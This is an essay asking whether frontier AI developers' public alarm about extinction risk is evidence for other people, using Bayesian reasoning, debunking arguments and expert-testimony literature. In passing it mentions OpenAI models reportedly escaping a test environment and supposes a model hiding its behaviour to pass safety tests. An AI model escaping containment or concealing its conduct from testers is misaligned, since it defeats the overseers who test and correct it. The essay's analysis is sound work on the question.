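# Should AI Developers' Alarm Count as Evidence of Catastrophic Risk?

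## What AI developers have said, and what is in dispute

In September 2026 several people who build advanced AI systems said in public that the technology could kill everyone, possibly within a few years. They worked, or had worked until recently, at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, three of the handful of companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier systems. They mainly feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, rather than the chatbots and coding tools already on sale. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control the result. The statements set off a political scramble and an argument about how much other people should change their estimates of the danger when the people who make a technology say it frightens them.

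### The September statements

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, started the dispute on Tuesday 8 September when he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Maxwell (2026) reproduced the main posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this might happen before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and wrote that, if anything, senior people soften their phrasing for the press and admit to fear in private.

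That second claim, the most often repeated, is about what other people believe, not a new experiment or accident. Gizmodo noted that Coxon himself acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about the views of the industry's leaders. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake. Any weight the posts carry therefore comes mostly from the fact that people in that position hold these beliefs.

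Within hours, Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and said of the chance, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Gaydio also quoted him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried instead about AI building a smarter version of itself, which he thought was happening faster than expected. GDN Online observed that he did not spell out how AI would kill all humans.

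Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, also wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees are more concerned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected posts from nine people, including Coxon and Hubinger. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet, and that his own job had been to think about how to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment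 at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, counted at least four earlier episodes since 2023 in which people, several of them more senior than Coxon, had said much the same. Coxon's post reached a far larger audience, passing 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the gap partly to existing public anger about data centers and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false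 one. The view count therefore has no bearing on whether Coxon is right, but the number of colleagues who agreed in public may have some, depending on how independently they formed their views.

### What the July letter asked for

Six weeks earlier, a much larger group had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was much milder. It appeared on 28 July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. An early version had 1,171 signers from frontier AI companies, and the number had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

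The statement says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that nothing guarantees this. It says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It acknowledges that nobody can say how much that would speed up progress, but warns of "a real risk" that capabilities run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". According to the statement, each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It therefore makes one request, that the US government support an international effort to build the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

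The signers of the statement wanted help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) accurately reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. ABC13's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, instead reported that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, and it does not use the word "extinction" or give any probability.

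The comments that some signers attached show that people with very different views could sign the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign for Schulman's reason. The letter is good evidence that many developers, including some of the most senior, regard loss of control as a real possibility worth preparing for, but it is not evidence that 1,300 of them share Hubinger's estimate.

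### How people took the warnings

Reactions to the September posts fell into three main groups. Some held that the developers know best. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), judged that "it seems reckless not to take them seriously" because they see models that the public has not. Others suspected salesmanship. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock market listings, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third group thought the developers were sincere but mistaken. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributed the companies' course to a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation and did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent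 on their own.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in more detail that the alarm is sincere. People in and around AI safety have been writing about the same fear since the mid-2000s, when there was no product to promote. Goedecke thinks this record has earned them the right to be "treated as sincere". Yet he calls himself conflicted about the risk and, when pressed, sides with his intuition that it is "too silly to credit". These views are consistent, because a long record of voicing a fear is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

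In October the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that despite all the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger there had been "little interrogation of their provenance". He wrote that the prevailing assumption was that since these people make the technology, "surely they know best". Ball's own explanation for the claims is that the industry has cultivated a myth of special genius so successfully that its members now seem to believe it. This is an explanation about the industry's culture, and he offers little to show how any particular researcher arrived at any particular estimate. But his complaint holds even if his explanation is wrong, and it also applies to people who trust the developers, because "they have seen the models" is itself a claim about where a belief came from and needs support.

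### Developers, outsiders and p(doom)

In this dispute, a developer, or "insider", is someone who builds frontier AI systems or did until recently. The term includes safety staff at the companies, so Hubinger counts as a developer just as Coxon does. An outsider is someone who judges AI risk without having built the systems. Outsiders may or may not be experts; Newport, for example, is a computer scientist.

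Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, deaths on a global scale, or permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. A person's own estimate of that chance is informally called p(doom), a term people use loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The same article lists guesses ranging from 99.99%, by AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs.

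Developers agree less than they appear to, because their warnings refer to different outcomes and time frames. Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which leaves about four years, and attached no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a longer period, to 2036. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Maxwell also described Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the sentence Hubinger posted.

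Some critics object to giving any numbers at all. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, wrote in response to Hubinger that a percentage from someone with the title "alignment science lead" sounds to most people like an expert's measurement. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) calls such figures "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", meaning personal beliefs that rest largely on prior assumptions. Hinton says nearly the same about his own estimate of 10% to 20%, explaining that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". This is a fair warning about precision, but the figures are still informative. A person who says 10% thinks the risk is far higher than a person who says one in a million does,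 and a listener can ask why they differ.

### Three senses of alarm

"Alarm" can mean a feeling such as dread at the pace of events, a private probability that a person would act on, or a public warning worded for an audience. People discussing the September posts constantly switched between these meanings, though a person can have one kind of alarm without another. Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, replied to Hubinger in a post that Zeteo reprinted, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". He then called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and keep to a safe path. Wolfe expressed a strong feeling and gave a public warning without having an estimate of the probability of extinction. A reporter counting frightened employees would include him, but a survey asking for the chance of extinction would get either no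 answer or a number he made up on the spot.

If Coxon is right that executives tone down in public what they say in private, their public warnings understate their fear. Listeners also misinterpret the warnings. Axios observed that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the company's next generation of planes has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

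Developers' alarm can mean a public warning, private dread, or an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and different doubts apply to each. A wish to raise a company's valuation could explain a public warning, but it does much less to explain dread that someone confesses to a friend. Feeling responsible for the outcome might deepen a developer's dread, and might or might not change their probability estimate. Sincerity alone cannot establish that the alarm is evidence of risk, since someone can be honest about a fear that has grown for reasons unrelated to how likely the feared outcome is.

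### Two neighbouring questions

Whether developers' alarm is evidence of danger for other people is a narrower question than how large the danger is, which also depends on arguments and experiments that outsiders can examine for themselves. A reader might find those arguments convincing and put the risk high, yet think the developers' fear adds nothing to them. Another might treat the fear as real evidence and still end with a low estimate. For example, someone who triples an estimate of 0.1% after hearing Hubinger has made a large update but still puts the risk at 0.3%.

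What should be done is a separate question, and Forlini (2026) faulted Coxon for leaving the public without an answer to it. But people who disagree about the danger can agree about policy. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence at all. He still wants both companies to stop developing long-running, unsupervised agents equipped with hacking tools, because he thinks those agents could do great harm without being superintelligent. The July letter likewise asks for a policy without committing its signers to any estimate.

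Within a day, the three questions were being treated as one. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, wrote to Andy Burnham on Wednesday 9 September calling for a multinational treaty on AI, and cited Hubinger's comments in support. That moves from one man's stated belief to an international agreement, and the disputed step is whether his belief is evidence of the danger. Axios urged Congress to pay attention but conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Most people may well be unable to check them directly, but they can still ask how likely someone in Hubinger's position would be to say what he said if the danger were small.

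## When one person's worry is evidence for another

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A smoke detector that sounds for every fire and almost never otherwise gives strong evidence of fire. One that also sounds whenever somebody makes toast gives weak evidence, even if it never misses a fire. The strength of developers' alarm as evidence likewise depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of their alarm if the danger is high divided by its probability if the danger is low. If the ratio is 1, developers are equally likely to be alarmed either way, so their alarm is not evidence of danger, even if it is sincere.

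### Updating on one alarm

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, one chance for and nineteen against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is on course for a catastrophe, and then learns that a developer is alarmed. If the developer had an 80% chance of being alarmed if AI is on that course and a 40% chance if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The listener's odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, or two chances in 21, so the estimate rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

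These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can observe how many developers would be alarmed if AI were safe. The ratio depends on how well alarm tracks danger, not on how frightened the developer is.

If a developer's alarm is a reason to worry, a developer's calm should be somewhat reassuring. On the same figures, a developer has a 20% chance of being calm if the danger is high and a 60% chance if it is low, a ratio of one third. Meeting a calm developer should therefore lower the estimated chance of high danger from 5% to 1.7%. A listener who would dismiss calm developers as complacent whatever the danger should not treat alarmed ones as informative.

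Now suppose that developers feel responsible for what they build and so worry more readily, making the chance of alarm 90% if the danger is high and 70% if it is low. The ratio drops to 1.29, and one alarm raises the estimate only from 5% to 6.3%. Calm is just as reassuring as before, because its chances, 10% if the danger is high and 30% if it is low, still have a ratio of one to three, but the listener will encounter it half as often.

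### Ten alarms, or one alarm ten times

With a ratio of 2, each further alarm doubles the odds, provided the developers are independent. They are independent if, at a given level of danger, one developer's alarm doesn't make another's more likely. Ten independent alarms multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the estimate from 5% to 98%. If nine of the ten developers are just repeating what the first told them, the ten alarms count as one and the estimate rises only to 9.5%.

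Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small chance of a common cause greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that something in the developers' culture would have alarmed all ten of them whatever the danger, and a nine in ten chance that they judged independently. The combined ratio then falls from 1,024 to just under 2, and the estimate from 98% to 9.4%. If the danger is low, ten developers judging independently would all be alarmed only about once in 10,000 cases, so the common cause is by far the most likely explanation of unanimous alarm. In this simple model, one calm developer among the ten would rule out the common cause and bring the estimate to 90%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real cultures influence people's views without fully determining them, but it is a reason for outsiders to value open disagreement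 inside the companies.

Real witnesses are useful but fallible. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study how much more confident a listener should become when reports from "independent and partially reliable sources" fit together. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines how several independent witnesses can make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one.

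For example, two witnesses to a theft might each have a 50% chance of having recognized the thief, and otherwise name a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects and both witnesses name the same one, the probability that this suspect is guilty is 90%. With a hundred equally likely suspects, it is 99%, even though the person named began with only a 1% chance of being guilty, because two people guessing at random would rarely name the same person.

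Extinction is an odd thing for engineers to predict of their own product, so it would be striking if ten of them had predicted it without any contact. But AI developers were not picking at random from many possible outcomes. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, observes that few people outside a small "rationalist-adjacent" community take the prediction very seriously. Someone in such a community could easily come to repeat it without any special insight into the systems. Anna Wang's remark that the fear is common among her peers confirms that many developers share it, but also suggests that they talk to one another about it.

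Wennerberg also describes a case where one alarm followed from another. The AI Futures Project had newly forecast that AI able to match an AI lab's employees would arrive during 2027. Commenting on that forecast, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI pursuing the wrong goals would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Shlegeris may well have had reasons of his own, but a listener who counts the forecast and the comment as two separate alarms is probably counting some of the same reasoning twice.

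*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and objects that any number of experts "all subject to the same inherent cognitive biases" is a poor substitute for rigorous evidence. Shared biases do make the number of worried experts much weaker evidence than it appears. But to show that it is no evidence at all, one would have to argue separately that these biases would have alarmed everyone regardless of the danger.

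### The debunking argument

One such argument appeals to felt responsibility, a person's own sense that preventing a harm, or having caused it, falls on them. Its steps are these:

1. Developers feel responsible for what AI may do.
2. That feeling raises their estimates of the danger, whatever the truth.
3. So they would be about as alarmed if the danger were small.
4. So their alarm is little or no evidence that the danger is large.

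Philosophers have debated arguments of this form mostly about morality and religion. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* recounts the argument that evolution would have led people to believe that stealing is wrong whether or not it is, and that the belief therefore loses support. Andrew Ng's *The Psychology of AI Doom* attributes some of the developers' alarm to a wish for investment and attention. The charge considered here is kinder, because a developer can feel responsible and have nothing to gain.

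Developers plausibly feel responsible, but the way they talk is mixed evidence for this. In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann (2026) accepts that their fears are genuine but complains that they describe the risk as if no human would be accountable for it. He writes that they typically warn that some ominous AI will kill everyone, not that "Anthropic will kill all humans". We might expect people troubled by their own part in a disaster to mention it more often. But Coxon did accuse his former employers by name, and talking impersonally could be a way of coping with guilt.

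Psychology experiments on accountability and responsibility bear on whether feeling responsible raises people's estimates of risk. Even if it does, the third step does not follow automatically. In the worked example, feeling responsible raised the chance of alarm in both cases, but the alarm was still evidence because developers were more likely to be alarmed in one case (90%) than in the other (70%). For the alarm to be no evidence at all, the feeling would have to make them 90% likely to be alarmed either way. Surveys that compare builders with informed outsiders give some indication of how much of the alarm depends on being a builder.

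Even when the argument succeeds, it gives the listener no reason to lower their estimate of the risk. A ratio of 1 leaves that estimate at 5%, where it began. Someone who goes from "their fear is only guilt" to "so the risk is negligible" needs another reason for the second claim.

### Why the origin of a belief can matter

The debunking argument concerns only whether developers' alarm is evidence of risk, so it does not commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it. Someone who argues that AI must be safe because developers feel guilty does commit it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene is in fact a ring, but if chemists had had no evidence besides the daydream, they would have had little reason to believe it.

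Explaining what caused a belief does not always undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory also justifies the belief. Similarly, if a developer is alarmed because she watched a model break out of a test environment, what she saw justifies her alarm. But if she is alarmed because she helped build the model and could not bear to be at fault, the cause has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

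Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning that an irrelevant influence shaped a belief should make someone doubt it. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a particular distinction about meaning and that Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Upbringing and schooling influence nearly everything people believe, so if every irrelevant influence undermined a belief, nobody would be justified in believing much. But Vavova also rejects the opposite view, that people with good reasons can simply count themselves lucky that their background led them to the truth.

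Vavova bases her solution on an imagined experiment. Volunteers read some data on pet therapy and find it convincing. They then learn that half of them had first watched a video with subliminal cues that biased how they read the data. A volunteer cannot reply that pet therapy does work and that she must therefore have been in the unbiased half, because that assumes what is in doubt. The experimenter might also be under some hidden influence, but has no particular reason to think so and need not worry. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it.

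By this standard, developers cannot answer the debunking argument by insisting that the danger is real. Critics need evidence that guilt probably distorted the developers' judgement, not just that it might have, because almost any feeling might distort almost any judgement.

White suspected that worries of this kind are really about disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because equally able philosophers think otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect. If she is right, even complete agreement among developers could not show that they are free of a shared bias.

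### Known and unknown bias

If feeling responsible always had the same known effect on developers' estimates, listeners could correct for it, just as they could correct for a bathroom scale they knew read two kilograms heavy. Suppose the feeling doubles the odds of catastrophe in every developer's mind. When a developer says 10%, or odds of 1:9, a listener can work out that the developer would otherwise have said 1:18, or about 5.3%. But if the listener knows only that the feeling multiplies the odds by something between 1 and 20, the developer's estimate without it could have been anywhere from about 0.6% to 10%. As Vavova points out, people generally cannot correct for an influence without knowing what effect it had.

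Asking more developers helps only up to a point. Suppose each developer's estimate contains a personal error with variance s² and a shared bias of unknown size with variance t². Variance measures how widely the errors spread. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of s²/n + t². If s² and t² are both 1, going from one developer to ten cuts the total from 2 to 1.1, but no number of developers can bring it below 1.

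In the worked example, the alarm became weaker evidence even though the listener knew exactly how feeling responsible changed the chances of alarm. This happened because the listener heard only whether the developer was alarmed. Once feeling responsible has pushed most developers past the threshold for alarm, the listener can't distinguish those with strong reasons from those with weak ones. Similarly, knowing that a smoke detector is oversensitive doesn't help anyone tell whether toast or a fire set it off. A developer who gives a number, and especially one who says what has changed it, is therefore more useful to a listener than one who says only that things are frightening.

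A wish to avoid responsibility could also lead developers to underestimate the risk, by keeping them from thinking about it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he had resisted thinking about the subject because it might "force me to face up to moral responsibilities". He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Developers have a stronger motive to avoid the subject than Gowers, who does not build AI, because they might lose their careers as well as their peace of mind if they concluded that the risk was high. In Gowers's example, the belief also produces the sense of responsibility. If that is the usual order, the most alarmed developers would tend to feel the most responsible even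 if the feeling had no effect on their estimates.

### When the reasons are public

Some critics think developers deserve little deference. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that nobody should train any more radiologists. According to the essay, Hinton was wrong because he understood image recognition but had not asked what else radiologists do. By the same reasoning, someone can know how to train a language model without knowing what it would do to the world. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, claims that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

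Failed forecasts are a good reason to move the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The ratio would be below 1 only if developers were more likely to be alarmed when the danger was low than when it was high, and a mistake about radiologists' jobs doesn't show that. Part of the question is also within the developers' field, such as whether anyone knows how to control a system more capable than its makers.

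A subtler argument grants that experts know more and holds that their authority stops mattering once they have explained themselves. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, compares Barry, a famous geologist, with Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each flatly asserts something surprising about rocks, a sensible listener believes Barry and doubts Charles. But if both then give equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage left. Yudkowsky explains this as a causal chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce arguments for it, and the arguments produce the expert's belief. Someone who can fully examine the arguments therefore learns nothing more from the belief:

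P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In the same way, someone who knows that the sprinkler is running learns nothing more about whether the path is slippery by hearing that it is night, even if the sprinkler runs only at night. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that one could rearrange the words to show that authority makes the evidence irrelevant. But the reasoning does not work in reverse, because someone who knows that Barry believes something does not yet know how good his reasons are, and can still learn from hearing them.

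Treating developers' alarm as evidence can mean counting the same arguments twice. Suppose the published arguments alone raise a listener's estimate of catastrophic risk from 5% to 12%, and the listener fully understands them. If a developer is alarmed because of those same arguments, the listener should stay at 12%.

Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can do entirely without authority. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence, and they may judge a step in an argument by intuitions that took decades to form. A commenter whom he addresses as Robin added that people rarely give their full technical case and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually defer too much when they could partly judge for themselves. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, saw the opposite problem in current politics, where audiences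 overrate their ability to follow an argument and skilled cranks take advantage. A single flaw can make an argument fail, and a partial check may not find it.

Gowers has tried to judge the case for himself. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and later asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers accepted because he was unsure how worried he should be and knew that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was. He took their alarm as a reason to look into the arguments, which is a sensible response for anyone with the time.

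He pictures the debate in layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then the replies to those, and so on. He says that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he argued to Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. By October 2026 he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, and found it better than he expected. He was still "far too uncertain" to press any particular position on his readers.

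If a mathematician as able as Gowers can spend weeks on the arguments and remain that unsure, most people will not get far enough to rely on the arguments instead of the developers' testimony. For them, the developers' alarm is still some evidence that there may be good replies to the objections that first come to mind. If Gowers became alarmed himself, that would be evidence that the book's argument can hold up under careful reading, but it would not be independent evidence of the danger, since he would be relying on the same book as many others. Although he can test published reasoning as well as almost anyone, he cannot check what developers have seen in unreleased systems and not written down.

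## What developers are in a position to know

Developers' access to unreleased systems should count more for some parts of the case for catastrophe than for others. That case combines claims about what present and unreleased systems do, how fast they improve, whether anyone can control them, and how governments and societies will respond. A developer may know a lot about one of these and no more than a newspaper reader about another.

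Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that its makers then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that the rest of society then fails to contain the damage. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. If developers know for certain from their work that such AI is coming, the first figure rises to 100% and the total to 10%. To raise this outsider's estimate further, developers would need to know something about control or society's response, not just about capabilities.

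### What developers see

Developers have a large advantage in judging how current systems behave. They use models before release, can read full test records, and know about failures their company fixed before outsiders could notice. When two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, an incident that became public in July 2026, outsiders learned the outcome, while people at OpenAI could presumably study what the models had done at each step. But most alarmed developers fear future systems rather than present ones. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and Hubinger called the risk from present models low. So far, developers have mostly seen evidence about possible precursors of the danger.

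They also get early information about the speed of improvement, because they see the results of training runs before the public does and know how much of their own work AI now does. Some of this became public in the July letter, which said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Outside researchers have trouble measuring progress fast enough to keep up. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives an example from her colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which open-source programmers worked slightly slower with early-2025 AI tools than without them. In February 2026 it reported that the design of its experiment on late-2025 tools had broken down, because participants who were afraid of having to do their normal tasks without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on. These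 programmers had formed a strong opinion of the tools before anyone could measure the effect. Such opinions can be wrong, as in the original trial, where participants believed that AI was speeding them up.

Developers can know that their company has no method for controlling a superintelligence, whereas an outsider who finds no published method can't rule out an unpublished one. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he would surely know. This may be the most useful piece of inside information in the September posts, and it doesn't depend on his 10% figure. It doesn't establish whether anyone will find a method in time, or how badly things would go without one.

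Developers have the smallest advantage in predicting how governments and societies will respond. They do see how their own company behaves under pressure. Coxon, for example, said he had not seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to competition, and his remark is easier to believe because it did nothing to help his case. But training models doesn't teach developers how legislatures, armies or hospitals act in an emergency. Gold complains that the people who give extinction estimates often have narrow expertise in alignment and lack broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail.

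### Goldman's tests

When experts conflict, a layperson can try to judge the issue or the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls judging the issue extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of training. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to judge the experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. In this comparison, developers are witnesses to how unreleased models behave, but not to how a government deals with a superintelligence, since that has not happened yet.

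Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate even if they can't check the experts' claims. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never can, the first probably knows more, although quickness and polish can mislead. This test is useful for the dispute about control, where both sides publish their arguments, but much less so for claims about an unreleased model, because critics who have never used the model can't rebut even a false claim.

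Counting the experts on each side requires care, and Goldman states exactly when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Let X and Y be two experts and H the claim that both believe. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A guru's blind followers fail this test because they would agree whether or not the guru was right. Y can pass it by reaching the belief separately, or by examining X's reasons critically enough to have caught a mistake. Two developers who each read the full record of a model's escape could pass, even if they worked at the same company and discussed it. Developers have mostly read the same essays and forecasts about society's response, so the hundredth worried colleague adds very little evidence on that question.

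Goldman counts credentials as a form of agreement too, because the people who award them vouch for the holder's knowledge and methods. A senior post in alignment science is good evidence that other specialists respect someone's alignment research, but no institution certifies people in predicting extinction.

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can influence conclusions. Studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies with drug-company sponsors. In that case, company funding was associated with more favorable findings about the product, whereas alarmed AI developers are warning about their own products.

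Goldman suspects that track records are the layperson's best evidence. He argues that people can sometimes check predictions in a field they don't understand, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later become one that anybody can assess. In 2001, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see whether it happens.

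Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an unreleased model once the company releases it, often within months, and claims about the speed of progress within a year or two. They cannot check claims about controlling a superintelligence until someone builds one. If a prediction of human extinction is correct, nobody will be left to confirm it. Outsiders can therefore build a record of how well particular developers predict capabilities, but that record will be only indirect evidence for those developers' views on control and society.

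### When to trust a gut feeling

Mizrahi is more pessimistic about experts in general. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that they are vulnerable to nearly the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. That seems too sweeping, because experts do far better at some tasks than at others.

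The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition can be trusted. Their work applies to p(doom) estimates if Hinton is right that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

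Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found over many years that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is not a good guide to accuracy either. When Kahneman was a young psychologist assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army, he felt certain he could predict how they would perform, even after statistics from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless.

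Developers who work with current models every day are more like the nurses. They see many responses and often find out within minutes whether a model did what they expected. Their intuitions about the speed of progress deserve somewhat less trust, because major new models arrive far less often. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are developing faster than people can anticipate, which suggests that progress has surprised developers too.

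It is harder to judge how much developers know about controlling AI. They quickly learn whether a safety technique works on today's models, but nobody has practiced on a system more capable than its makers. Similarly, firefighters with decades of experience may have none with the kind of fire Kahneman and Klein mention, in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and his predictions came true. If an AI model could hide what it was doing, each test it passed would make its developers more confident that it was safe, for a similarly bad reason. That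 would tend to make developers too calm, so it isn't a reason for outsiders to discount their alarm.

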